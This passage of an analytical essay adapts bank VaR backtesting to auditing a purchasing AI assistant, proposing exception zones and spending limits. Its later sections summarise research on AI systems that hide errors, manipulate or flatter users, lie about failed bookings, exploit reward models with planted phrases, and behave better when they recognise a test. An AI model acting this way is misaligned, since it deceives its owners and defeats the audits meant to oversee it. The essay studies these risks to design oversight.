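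Letting banks replace their models can defeat the test even without a coding error. A backtest gives evidence about the model that made the forecasts, and that evidence may not apply to its successor. But if the count restarted with every new model, a bank could replace a bad one before enough evidence built up. A model with a true exception rate of 3% has only a 13% chance of staying in the green zone, with four or fewer exceptions, over 250 days. It has a 68% chance of having four or fewer after 125 days, when the bank could replace it and restart the count.

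A bank could also try several models on past data and submit one that passed. If ten models each had a true exception rate of 3% and their records were independent, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one had four or fewer exceptions in 250 days. Real candidates would have exceptions on many of the same days, which lowers the chance, but the submitted model's record would still look better than its future performance.

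Basel counts exceptions against the VaR the bank reported each day, whichever model produced it, so changing models does not erase earlier exceptions. The purchasing assistant needs a similar rule, because a supplier that updates its preference model every month will never collect a year of audits on one version. The firm should keep a single count across versions and have the supplier commit to each new version before the audits used to test it. It should still allow updates, since slow adjustment was a large part of what went wrong at the banks in 2008.

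## Zones and consequences for a deployed AI

Even if the design firm honestly counts exceptions across every version of the preference model, it still has to decide what to do when there are too many. A bank has to hold more capital, but a purchasing assistant has none, so its owner can reduce its authority to act instead.

### Authority in place of capital

The owner can limit how much the assistant spends, which items and suppliers it may choose, and which purchases it makes without asking. Each limit can tighten as the evidence against the model grows, as a capital requirement does. But capital absorbs a loss after it happens, while a spending limit caps the loss beforehand. (Some losses are too serious for either.)

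The counterpart of the standardised approach is a fixed rule that doesn't use the preference model, such as asking before every consequential purchase. The firm should define "consequential" by facts anyone can check: a price above $50, a supplier the firm has never used, or no right to a refund. If the preference model decided which purchases were consequential, its faults would affect the fallback rule too.

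Suppose the assistant spends $20,000 a month without asking, and the owner accepts losing 1% of that, or $200, on unwanted purchases. Suppose also that nine in ten such assistants have a true exception rate of 1% and the rest have 3%. The table shows what the owner should conclude from each number of exceptions in 250 audits, and the monthly spending limit that would keep the expected loss at $200.

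| Exceptions | Chance that the true rate is 3% | Expected exception rate | Monthly allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 1.3% | $15,300 |
| 6 | 36% | 1.7% | $11,700 |
| 7 | 63% | 2.3% | $8,800 |
| 8 | 84% | 2.7% | $7,500 |
| 9 | 94% | 2.9% | $6,900 |

These cuts are much harsher than the Basel penalties. Seven exceptions raise a bank's capital by about 22%, and an equivalent cut would leave the assistant with $16,400 a month and an expected loss of about $370. The Basel steps are small because doubling the exception rate from 1% to 2% moves the cut-off of a normal distribution by only about 13%. The same increase in the assistant's exception rate doubles the number of unwanted purchases for its owner.

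The allowances depend on the guess that one assistant in ten is bad. If half were bad, five exceptions alone would imply a 62% chance that an assistant's exception rate is 3%.

A bank pays for its own extra capital, but a smaller allowance mainly takes up the owner's time. The firm could give the supplier a reason to care about this by tying part of the supplier's fee to the share of purchases the assistant completes without asking. The supplier would then lose money from needlessly cautious floors as well as from exceptions.

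### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an illustration. It applies Basel's zones to the purchasing assistant, with invented dollar figures and no field trial behind it.

| | In 250 audits | In 1,000 audits | What the assistant may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 exceptions | 0–14 | Spend $20,000 a month without asking | The supplier explains each exception |
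| Amber | 5–9 | 15–23 | Spend a reduced allowance, with no new suppliers | The supplier looks for a common cause, and the owner rates a sample again |
| Red | 10 or more | 24 or more | Ask before every consequential purchase | The supplier repairs or replaces the model |
| Cluster trigger | 3 in any 10 successive audits | 3 in any 5 | Ask before every purchase of the affected kind | The owner reviews the purchases around each exception |

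The zones for 1,000 audits use the Basel Committee's two cut-offs, cumulative probabilities of 95% and 99.99%. They separate good models from bad ones far better than the zones for 250 audits. A model with a 3% exception rate has an 89% chance of reaching the red zone, up from 22%. An accurate model still has an 8% chance of landing in amber. With this much data, the firm could set the amber allowance from the observed exception rate, which would give about $13,300 for 15 exceptions and $8,700 for 23.

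The supplier should write the explanations for exceptions, because it can inspect the model and because banks have the same duty. The assistant provides its log of the information it had and the predictions it made before each purchase. Exceptions stay in the count even when they are explained.

### Cases A and B under the scheme

In Case A, the assistant has seven exceptions scattered through the year. It enters the amber zone at the fifth, and by the seventh its allowance has fallen to $8,800. The cut takes effect at once because the supplier is better placed than the owner to show that the model is sound. If second ratings reduce the count to four under a rule fixed in advance, the assistant regains its full allowance.

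Case B has only four exceptions, so on the count alone the assistant would stay in the green zone and keep spending $20,000 a month. The cluster trigger is meant for this situation. If the owner rates purchases the same day, it fires at audited decision 103, which is the third exception in a row and comes about 40 purchases after the first exception. An owner who does all the ratings on Fridays could find the whole cluster at once, after as many as 100 purchases.

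Case B also needs a different response. When exceptions are scattered, it is hard to tell which purchases to restrict, so a general spending cut makes sense. But a cluster usually has a specific cause. If all four exceptions are chairs, the assistant should ask before buying furniture and keep ordering toner as usual. If the supplier can't find a cause within two weeks, the firm could treat the assistant as amber.

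A perfect model would set off the trigger in only about 0.8% of years, but the trigger misses milder clusters. An assistant with a 6.5% exception rate in one month and 0.5% in the others would set it off about one year in ten, so the firm should still run the year-end tests for clustering.

### Getting authority back

A model in the red zone can keep making forecasts. Before each request for confirmation, the assistant records whether it would have bought the item on its own, and the owner shouldn't see this record before answering. If the assistant would have bought the item and the owner refuses, that counts as an exception. If 1,500 of the year's 5,000 purchases are consequential, the firm collects 250 of these trial decisions in two months instead of a year.

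One test for restoring a model's authority is four or fewer exceptions in 250 trial decisions. A model with a 3% exception rate has a 13% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 56% chance of passing at least once in a year if its supplier can retry every two months. Requiring two passes in a row cuts that model's chance to 1.6% per attempt, while 80% of accurate models still pass.

An assistant that passes the trial should restart on the lowest amber allowance, because the trial covers only consequential purchases and the owner may have answered some requests carelessly.

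When the supplier updates the model, the new version should inherit the old one's zone and exceptions, with each exception labelled by the version that caused it. If the new version is better, the firm can confirm that in the trial. If an assistant in the green zone gets a major update, the firm could audit one purchase in five for the first month. Those 83 audits would take about four hours of the owner's time, and a new version with a 10% exception rate would produce about eight exceptions among them.

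### Approving without reading

Unlike a bank's standardised formula, this fallback works only if the owner reads the requests. Reading 1,500 requests a year would take 75 hours at three minutes each, the time an audit takes, or 12.5 hours at 30 seconds each. A busy owner will be tempted to skim. If the assistant proposes 45 unwanted purchases and the owner approves half of them without reading, about 22 still go through.

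There is some evidence for this worry. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, although most of the requests may simply have been fine. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched their agents less closely when short of time or energy, and Wu's annotators missed most of the swapped answers. But none of these findings establishes the objection's claim that people become less careful as requests accumulate.

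The firm can measure how often the owner approves bad requests by planting a few, such as a duplicate order. Twenty a year would expose an owner who approves everything. They would not prove that the owner is careful, because even 20 refusals out of 20 are consistent with missing up to 14% of bad requests.

Asking less often should also help, because a fixed rule that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks about a few purchases and gets the owner to read each request. If raising the price threshold from $50 to $200 cut the number of requests to 300 a year, the owner could spend three minutes on each in a total of 15 hours. The assistant would then buy more small items unsupervised, so the firm should also keep a monthly cap on those.

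### Detecting a wrong model from ordinary choices

Exceptions are rare, so collecting enough of them to judge a model takes a long time. In earlier work, robotics researchers looked for a faster signal by checking whether their model could explain a person's choices at all.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a simulated robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The value of an action a is a weighted sum of its features:

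value(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

The person knows the weights θ, while the robot has to infer them from the orders. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. With an accurate model of the person, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person ever makes mistakes.

If the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features are less harmful. They make the robot more obedient, and it still does better than one that always obeys.

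A single choice can sometimes reveal a missing feature. Suppose the owner chooses among three chairs that cost $100, $200 and $300 and arrive in two, four and six days. If value is a weighted sum of only price and delivery time, the middle chair can never be the sole best choice, because any weights that make it better than one of the other chairs make it worse than the other. An owner who picks it must care about something else, perhaps the colour.

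Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it also finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. If the model has the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If too few match, the robot keeps obeying from then on, much as a trading desk falls back on the standardised approach. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

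Ten choices are far fewer than 250 audits, but the test gets weaker as models gain features. With ten options and nine or more features, some set of weights can usually explain any choice, even if an important feature is missing. The simulated people also had fixed preferences and made the kind of errors the robot assumed.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used real people and a measure of confidence. Their robot assumes that a person is more likely to demonstrate a movement x if its cost is low:

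P(x) ∝ exp(−β × cost(x))

The cost function is again a weighted sum of features. The robot estimates the weights together with β, which is high when the movement looks like a deliberate attempt to keep that sum low and near zero when the movement looks random. If β is low for every possible set of weights, none of the robot's explanations fits the movement, and the robot can stop and ask.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model covered the movement's efficiency and the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct explanation. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the model didn't cover, confidence was low for every explanation.

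The method was less reliable when the person started from a different position. Some movements away from the person's body then also kept the cup away from the laptop, and in such a case the robot confidently concluded that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A purchasing assistant could make the same mistake. If the owner rejects plastic chairs for environmental reasons, and those chairs are also the cheapest, the assistant may conclude that the owner dislikes cheap furniture.

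Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could ignore corrections it can't explain. When a user refuses a purchase, the assistant should always obey, but it could wait for an explanation before changing its model.

Newer systems such as PEARL and the permission model of Wu and colleagues also use confidence, but neither, as described, tests whether the model has the right features. Unexplained choices would give the design firm a useful early warning, but they can't replace the audits, because a model can be confident and wrong.

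### Who judges

Someone has to declare the zone and enforce the response. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) offers a useful standard for choosing who does this. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

The assistant, the supplier and the owner each fail at least one of the three conditions. The assistant would be judging its own model, and the robot's mistake about the laptop shows that a confident model can still be wrong. The supplier has the expertise but earns less if its product fails. The owner has the power to act and is the only one who can supply the ratings, but probably knows little statistics and may dislike being asked for approval.

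The firm could therefore divide the work. The contract sets the zones, and a simple program draws the sample and counts the exceptions. The owner rates the sample, and the supplier explains any exceptions. The firm keeps the log, and an outsider, such as its accountant, reruns the count once a year. The outsider needs only the recorded floors and the ratings, so the supplier can keep its code secret.

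AI companies have begun to invite outsiders to make much broader assessments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The following month Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

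The comparison with banking has limits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

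In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A supplier would have less reason to censor an exception count, which reveals little about how a model works.

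Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, not to ensure that an assistant understands its principal. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

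US guidance on bank models doesn't fill the gap either. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance lists backtesting as one of several ways to compare a model's output with real outcomes, and sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, although the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. It does cover simpler AI models, so it might apply to a statistical model that predicts an employee's approvals but not to an agent that acts on the predictions.

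In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced plans to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. For now, this guidance does not require a large US bank to count exceptions for an agent that buys its office supplies, though the bank must count them for its trading models.

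## Where the analogy breaks

A bank could choose to count exceptions for its purchasing agent even though no rule requires it. It would then treat a low count as evidence that the agent's preference model is good enough, as supervisors do for a trading desk. That inference depends on four premises:

1. Someone observes the outcome, and it means what it seems to mean.
2. The forecaster does not shape the outcome.
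3. The tested cases resemble the cases that matter.
4. Exceptions are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive.

All four are roughly true of a trading desk, but any of them can be false of the design firm's purchasing assistant. When one is false, the exception count may fall instead of rising.

### Approval and interest

Banks backtest value at risk against trading losses, which they sometimes have to estimate but which don't depend on whether anyone approved of the trade. The audit of a preference model relies on the owner's ratings, which are opinions. Suppose the assistant buys a $90 printer whose cartridges cost twice as much as those for rival printers. The owner hasn't seen the cartridge prices and rates the printer 85, well above its floor of 60, so the audit records a pass.

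A second rating can expose carelessness, but an owner who still doesn't know about the cartridges will give the same 85 next week. More audits won't help either. Suppose 5% of purchases have a flaw that would bring the rating below the floor if the owner knew about it, and the owner notices one in five of these flaws. The audit will find exceptions in 1% of purchases, which is the promised rate, when a well-informed owner would find them in 5%.

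The problem gets worse if the supplier trains the assistant on these ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training on feedback from people who see only part of what an AI did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The user then has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, a log with no error message gets a better rating than one that shows the error, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

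Write G for the true value of what the assistant did, and G_obs for the value that the user infers from what they see. Then

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

If a fully informed owner would have rated the printer 45, the overestimation is 40 points. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always look the same to the user, if the behaviour that earns the best ratings is not the best behaviour, it must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI gets better ratings while making people overestimate its work more. In *overjustification*, it makes people underestimate its work less but lowers the real value of that work. An assistant that wrote two pages justifying every stapler would be overjustifying, because the owner would have to read them.

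Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the user could see and would believe. In four small tests where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour, this led to the right one three times, once by luck. But the method requires specifying what the user would believe after seeing each possible log. Even then, different wishes can sometimes produce identical ratings, in which case no amount of data would show which wishes the user has.

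Some evidence from real use suggests that people approve of things that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

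Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had made judgments or acted against their values, and many of those conversations contained signs of regret. Ratings may therefore reflect a harm only after the user has noticed it. The evidence is indirect, because automated classifiers sorted the conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

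OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, where an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believes this contributed. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, so counting dissatisfied users would probably not have stopped the launch.

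### Reviewing later, with more information

The best remedy is to have the owner rate some purchases again once the consequences are clear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a chatbot that gave shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a product that had the feature, it was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid.

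When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings customers gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers instead rated the advice after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out, both satisfaction and utility rose. A language model simulated the customers in training, but a study with real participants also found improvements in both measures.

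The method works because the chatbot can raise a customer's expectations but cannot change the outcome the customer sees later. The design firm's review has to meet the same condition, so someone other than the assistant should look up the running costs and check prices at other shops. If the assistant writes the summary the owner reads before rating the printer again, the owner may still not learn about the cartridges.

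Suppose the firm does this for 50 of the 250 audited purchases, which takes 12.5 hours a year at 15 minutes each. The firm will find at least two exceptions 72% of the time if the informed exception rate is 5%, but only 9% of the time if the rate is 1%. It therefore has a reasonable chance of discovering a problem that the ordinary audit cannot reveal.

A review after three months, though, is too late to return most purchases, and luck has had longer to affect the result. Some facts will never be known, such as whether a supplier the assistant ignored would have done a better job.

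### An assistant that changes its owner's mind

One bank's VaR forecast normally has little effect on the next day's prices, but many banks using similar models can move the market together. Suppose several banks are each at a VaR limit of $10 million when volatility rises by half. Each bank's VaR becomes $15 million, and each has to sell a third of its portfolio to get back to the limit. The sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises VaR again. The economists Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create by reacting to events and to one another.

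This objection therefore partly applies to banks too. But forced selling makes losses larger, so it adds exceptions and supervisors can see that something is wrong. An assistant that influences its owner is more likely to raise its own ratings, which makes exceptions rarer.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises Bob's total rating over three or more steps will convert him. All of Bob's ratings are honest, and a backtest would find at most one exception.

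A purchasing assistant could get its owner used to one brand and then earn high ratings by buying it. The tests for clustering can detect ordinary drift because the assistant's forecasts lag behind the owner's wishes, but if the assistant caused the change, its forecasts may not lag.

Making the AI plan over a shorter period would remove the incentive to convert Bob, but other incentives of this kind would remain. Clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so an AI that considers only the next click has more reason to use it.

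The deeper difficulty is deciding which version of a person should judge the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Using people's final preferences rewards the AI for changing those preferences. Using their initial preferences can lock in views they would have outgrown, or push a man who dreams of being a poet into a life he turns out to hate. A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as the AI doing nothing, but in some of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only behaviour that passes.

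### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval can produce manipulation. The researchers had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

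One setting resembles the purchasing assistant's job. A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

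Counting exceptions would not reveal this. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same assistant, with 250 audits each and a true exception rate of 1%. The expected total is 2,500 exceptions. If 20 owners can be manipulated and the assistant's flattery cuts their exception rate to 0.2%, the expected total falls to 2,460. Testing each owner separately would not help, because the manipulated owners would have the fewest exceptions.

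Common safeguards were only partly effective. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model became only slightly less harmful, though it did better on the tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead.

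These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to manipulate. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice. A supplier that never trains its assistant on owners' ratings gives it much less incentive to manipulate the owners. Keeping only the audit ratings out of training is a weaker safeguard, because an assistant that learns to please owners outside the audit will probably please them in the audit too.

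### Comparing with people the assistant has not influenced

The firm can check whether the assistant has influenced its owner by comparing the owner with someone who doesn't use it. Suppose the owner and a colleague each rate 50 purchases in January and 50 similar ones in December, without knowing who chose them. Over the year, the owner's average rating for the brand the assistant picks most often rises from 60 to 80, while the colleague's rises from 60 to 65. The assistant may have caused the extra 15-point rise in the owner's ratings.

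If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points, so an effect of 15 points is unlikely to be chance, but an effect of 5 points could easily be. The comparison uses changes in ratings rather than the ratings themselves because the two people may always have disagreed about chairs. It also assumes that their tastes would otherwise have changed in the same way.

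A one-person firm has a harder time. The owner could keep one category of purchases away from the assistant, or write down in January what matters in a chair and reread it in December, but neither is as good as having an independent person.

Even a clear difference would not prove manipulation, because the assistant may have introduced the owner to a better brand. The firm can ask the owner to look at the evidence again, including alternatives the assistant did not show, and decide whether they still endorse the change. But the assistant may have influenced that judgment too.

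### Searching for the model's mistakes

A bank backtests every trading day, so the test covers every day that matters. A random sample of purchases similarly represents what the assistant currently buys, but it is much weaker evidence about what the assistant would buy with a larger catalogue or a more thorough search.

An assistant that picks the product with the highest predicted rating tends to overrate it, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good chairs. If the assistant searches more thoroughly, its choices can also get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

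Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then had a language model write n answers and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. The average gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain is 0.83 when choosing from 10 answers, rises to 1.00 with 150 and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

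Larger reward models and more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs with methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

More recent work relates safe optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true values of the options as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the model has learned from M comparisons and a share p of all options is relevant to the current choice. The average gain over an uninformed choice can then be at most

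σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the amount of optimisation, the same quantity as d² above. If every option is relevant, 250 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.5σ and 2,500 comparisons at most 4.1σ. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 17%.

The formula also gives a rough limit on searching. Choosing the best of 100 products gives a K of about 3.6, and choosing the best of 10,000 gives about 8.2. With 250 comparisons, the bound stops rising at a K of about 6.2, so the data can't support the larger search. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

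Over-optimisation is a risk, but it doesn't always happen. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of it in their 100-step training run on mathematics problems. But the firm shouldn't assume that a model with a good record at choosing from 100 products will do as well with 10,000.

Sellers can search for the model's mistakes too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes changes in wording that reverse a reward model's choice without changing the substance of either answer. In one example, the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the wrong one. The model then preferred the wrong answer. The researchers were looking for such failures, so their examples do not show how common the failures are in ordinary use. But a seller who found a phrase that worked could add it to every product description overnight, and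 the previous year's audits would not have shown the problem.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it counts

Regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. A preference model can have a very low average error and still cause very high regret.

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 chairs. The model correctly predicts the owner's ratings for 999 of them, and the highest of those ratings is 95. It predicts 100 for the remaining chair, which the owner would rate 0. The average error across all the chairs is only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. But the assistant buys the chair with the highest predicted rating, so its regret is 95 points every time. A test of 250 different chairs drawn at random would include the bad one only 25% of the time.

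The general result has the same cause. If a test gives an action a weight below e, the model can be as wrong as possible about that action and still have an average error below e times the length of the scale. The test therefore cannot guarantee low regret if the assistant can choose that action every time. This is a worst case, and a real model's errors may cause less regret.

Auditing actual purchases is a good defence. If the assistant buys the bad chair 100 times in 5,000 purchases, a random sample of 250 should include it about five times. Each would be an exception, because the assistant expected a rating near 100. The audit puts most weight on the products the assistant actually chooses, but it finds the mistake only after the firm has bought some bad chairs.

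A larger catalogue or a wider search can change what the assistant chooses, so the firm should treat either one like a major model update. For a while afterwards, it should audit more often and keep the spending limit lower.

### When a model can recognise a test

Researchers have found that recent language models can often tell a test from real use. Some mention the test in their written reasoning, and some behave better when they think they are being tested. A good result in a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour.

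A bank also knows that supervisors are testing its model, but this matters less because the test covers every trading day, leaving no untested days on which to use a worse model. The design firm gets much of the same protection by drawing its sample after each purchase.

The firm's other checks are easier to recognise. An assistant in the red zone may realise it is on trial because it has to ask before every consequential purchase. A fake invoice may contain an odd address or an impossible date. The firm can base fake invoices on real ones and keep the assistant's instructions the same during a trial. It should also continue random audits after the trial and compare the exception rates from the two periods. A rise from 1% during the trial to 4% afterwards needs investigation, whether the assistant recognised the trial or the purchases changed.

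### Harm that nobody can undo

Backtesting is a way to learn from failures, so it works only if the institution survives them. Capital lets a bank survive most exceptions, but it was not enough for the very worst losses of the 2008 crisis.

A firm cannot repair some of its assistant's mistakes with money. Suppose the assistant sends a client's confidential drawings to the wrong supplier while ordering custom furniture. The firm can apologise, but it cannot undo the disclosure, and it may lose the client over a single exception of this kind.

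If each purchase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in 5,000 purchases is 39%. The chance that the year's 250 audits include one is only 2.5%. The firm will probably learn about the first such mistake from an angry client, and by then an exception count is of little use.

A stress test makes rare situations common enough to study. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 involves a fraudulent invoice, and the assistant pays one fraudulent invoice in ten. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and a firm would need about 30,000 clean random audits to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. If the firm plants fake invoices instead, 29 refusals in a row are enough to rule out a 10% failure rate on fraudulent invoices at the same confidence level. This works only if the fakes resemble the real frauds. A stress test also covers only the dangers that somebody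 thought of, and nobody may think to test what happens to a client's drawings.

Limits set in advance work even when the model is wrong. The assistant cannot leak drawings that it cannot open, or pay a new bank account during a two-day hold. If the firm lets it take an irreversible action in only 50 purchases a year instead of 5,000, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake falls from 39% to about 0.5%. The limits also cause delays and more requests for approval, which the owner may not read carefully.

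Paying to keep an action reversible can also be worthwhile. If a $1,000 desk has a 3% chance of being unwanted and the firm cannot return it, the expected loss is $30. A returnable desk that costs $20 more is the better buy, as long as somebody notices the problem before the return period ends. The firm should therefore review expensive purchases soon after delivery and review a sample later, when more information is available.

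OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but it could not undo decisions that people had already made on the newer version's advice. One faulty update can also affect every customer at once. A supplier could release each update to one firm in 20 first, to limit how many firms are exposed before the early results come in.

The table shows whether each premise holds for the purchasing assistant. It splits the third and fourth premises by case because their answers vary.

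| Premise | Verdict | Repair or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings reflect the owner's interests | Holds with a repair | The owner reviews a sample later, using facts that the assistant did not supply |
| The assistant does not shape the ratings | Fails if the supplier trains it on owners' approval; otherwise holds with a repair | Comparison with an uninfluenced person can reveal large effects but may miss small ones |
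| Audited purchases resemble the assistant's other current purchases | Holds | A program draws the sample at random after each purchase |
| Past purchases resemble those under a new model, catalogue or spending limit | Fails | The firm needs new audits and a lower limit while it collects them |
| Exceptions are survivable, for small or returnable purchases | Holds with a repair | Spending caps and prompt review keep losses small |
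| Exceptions are survivable, for irreversible actions | Fails | The firm needs stress tests and prior limits, because the first exception may be one too many |
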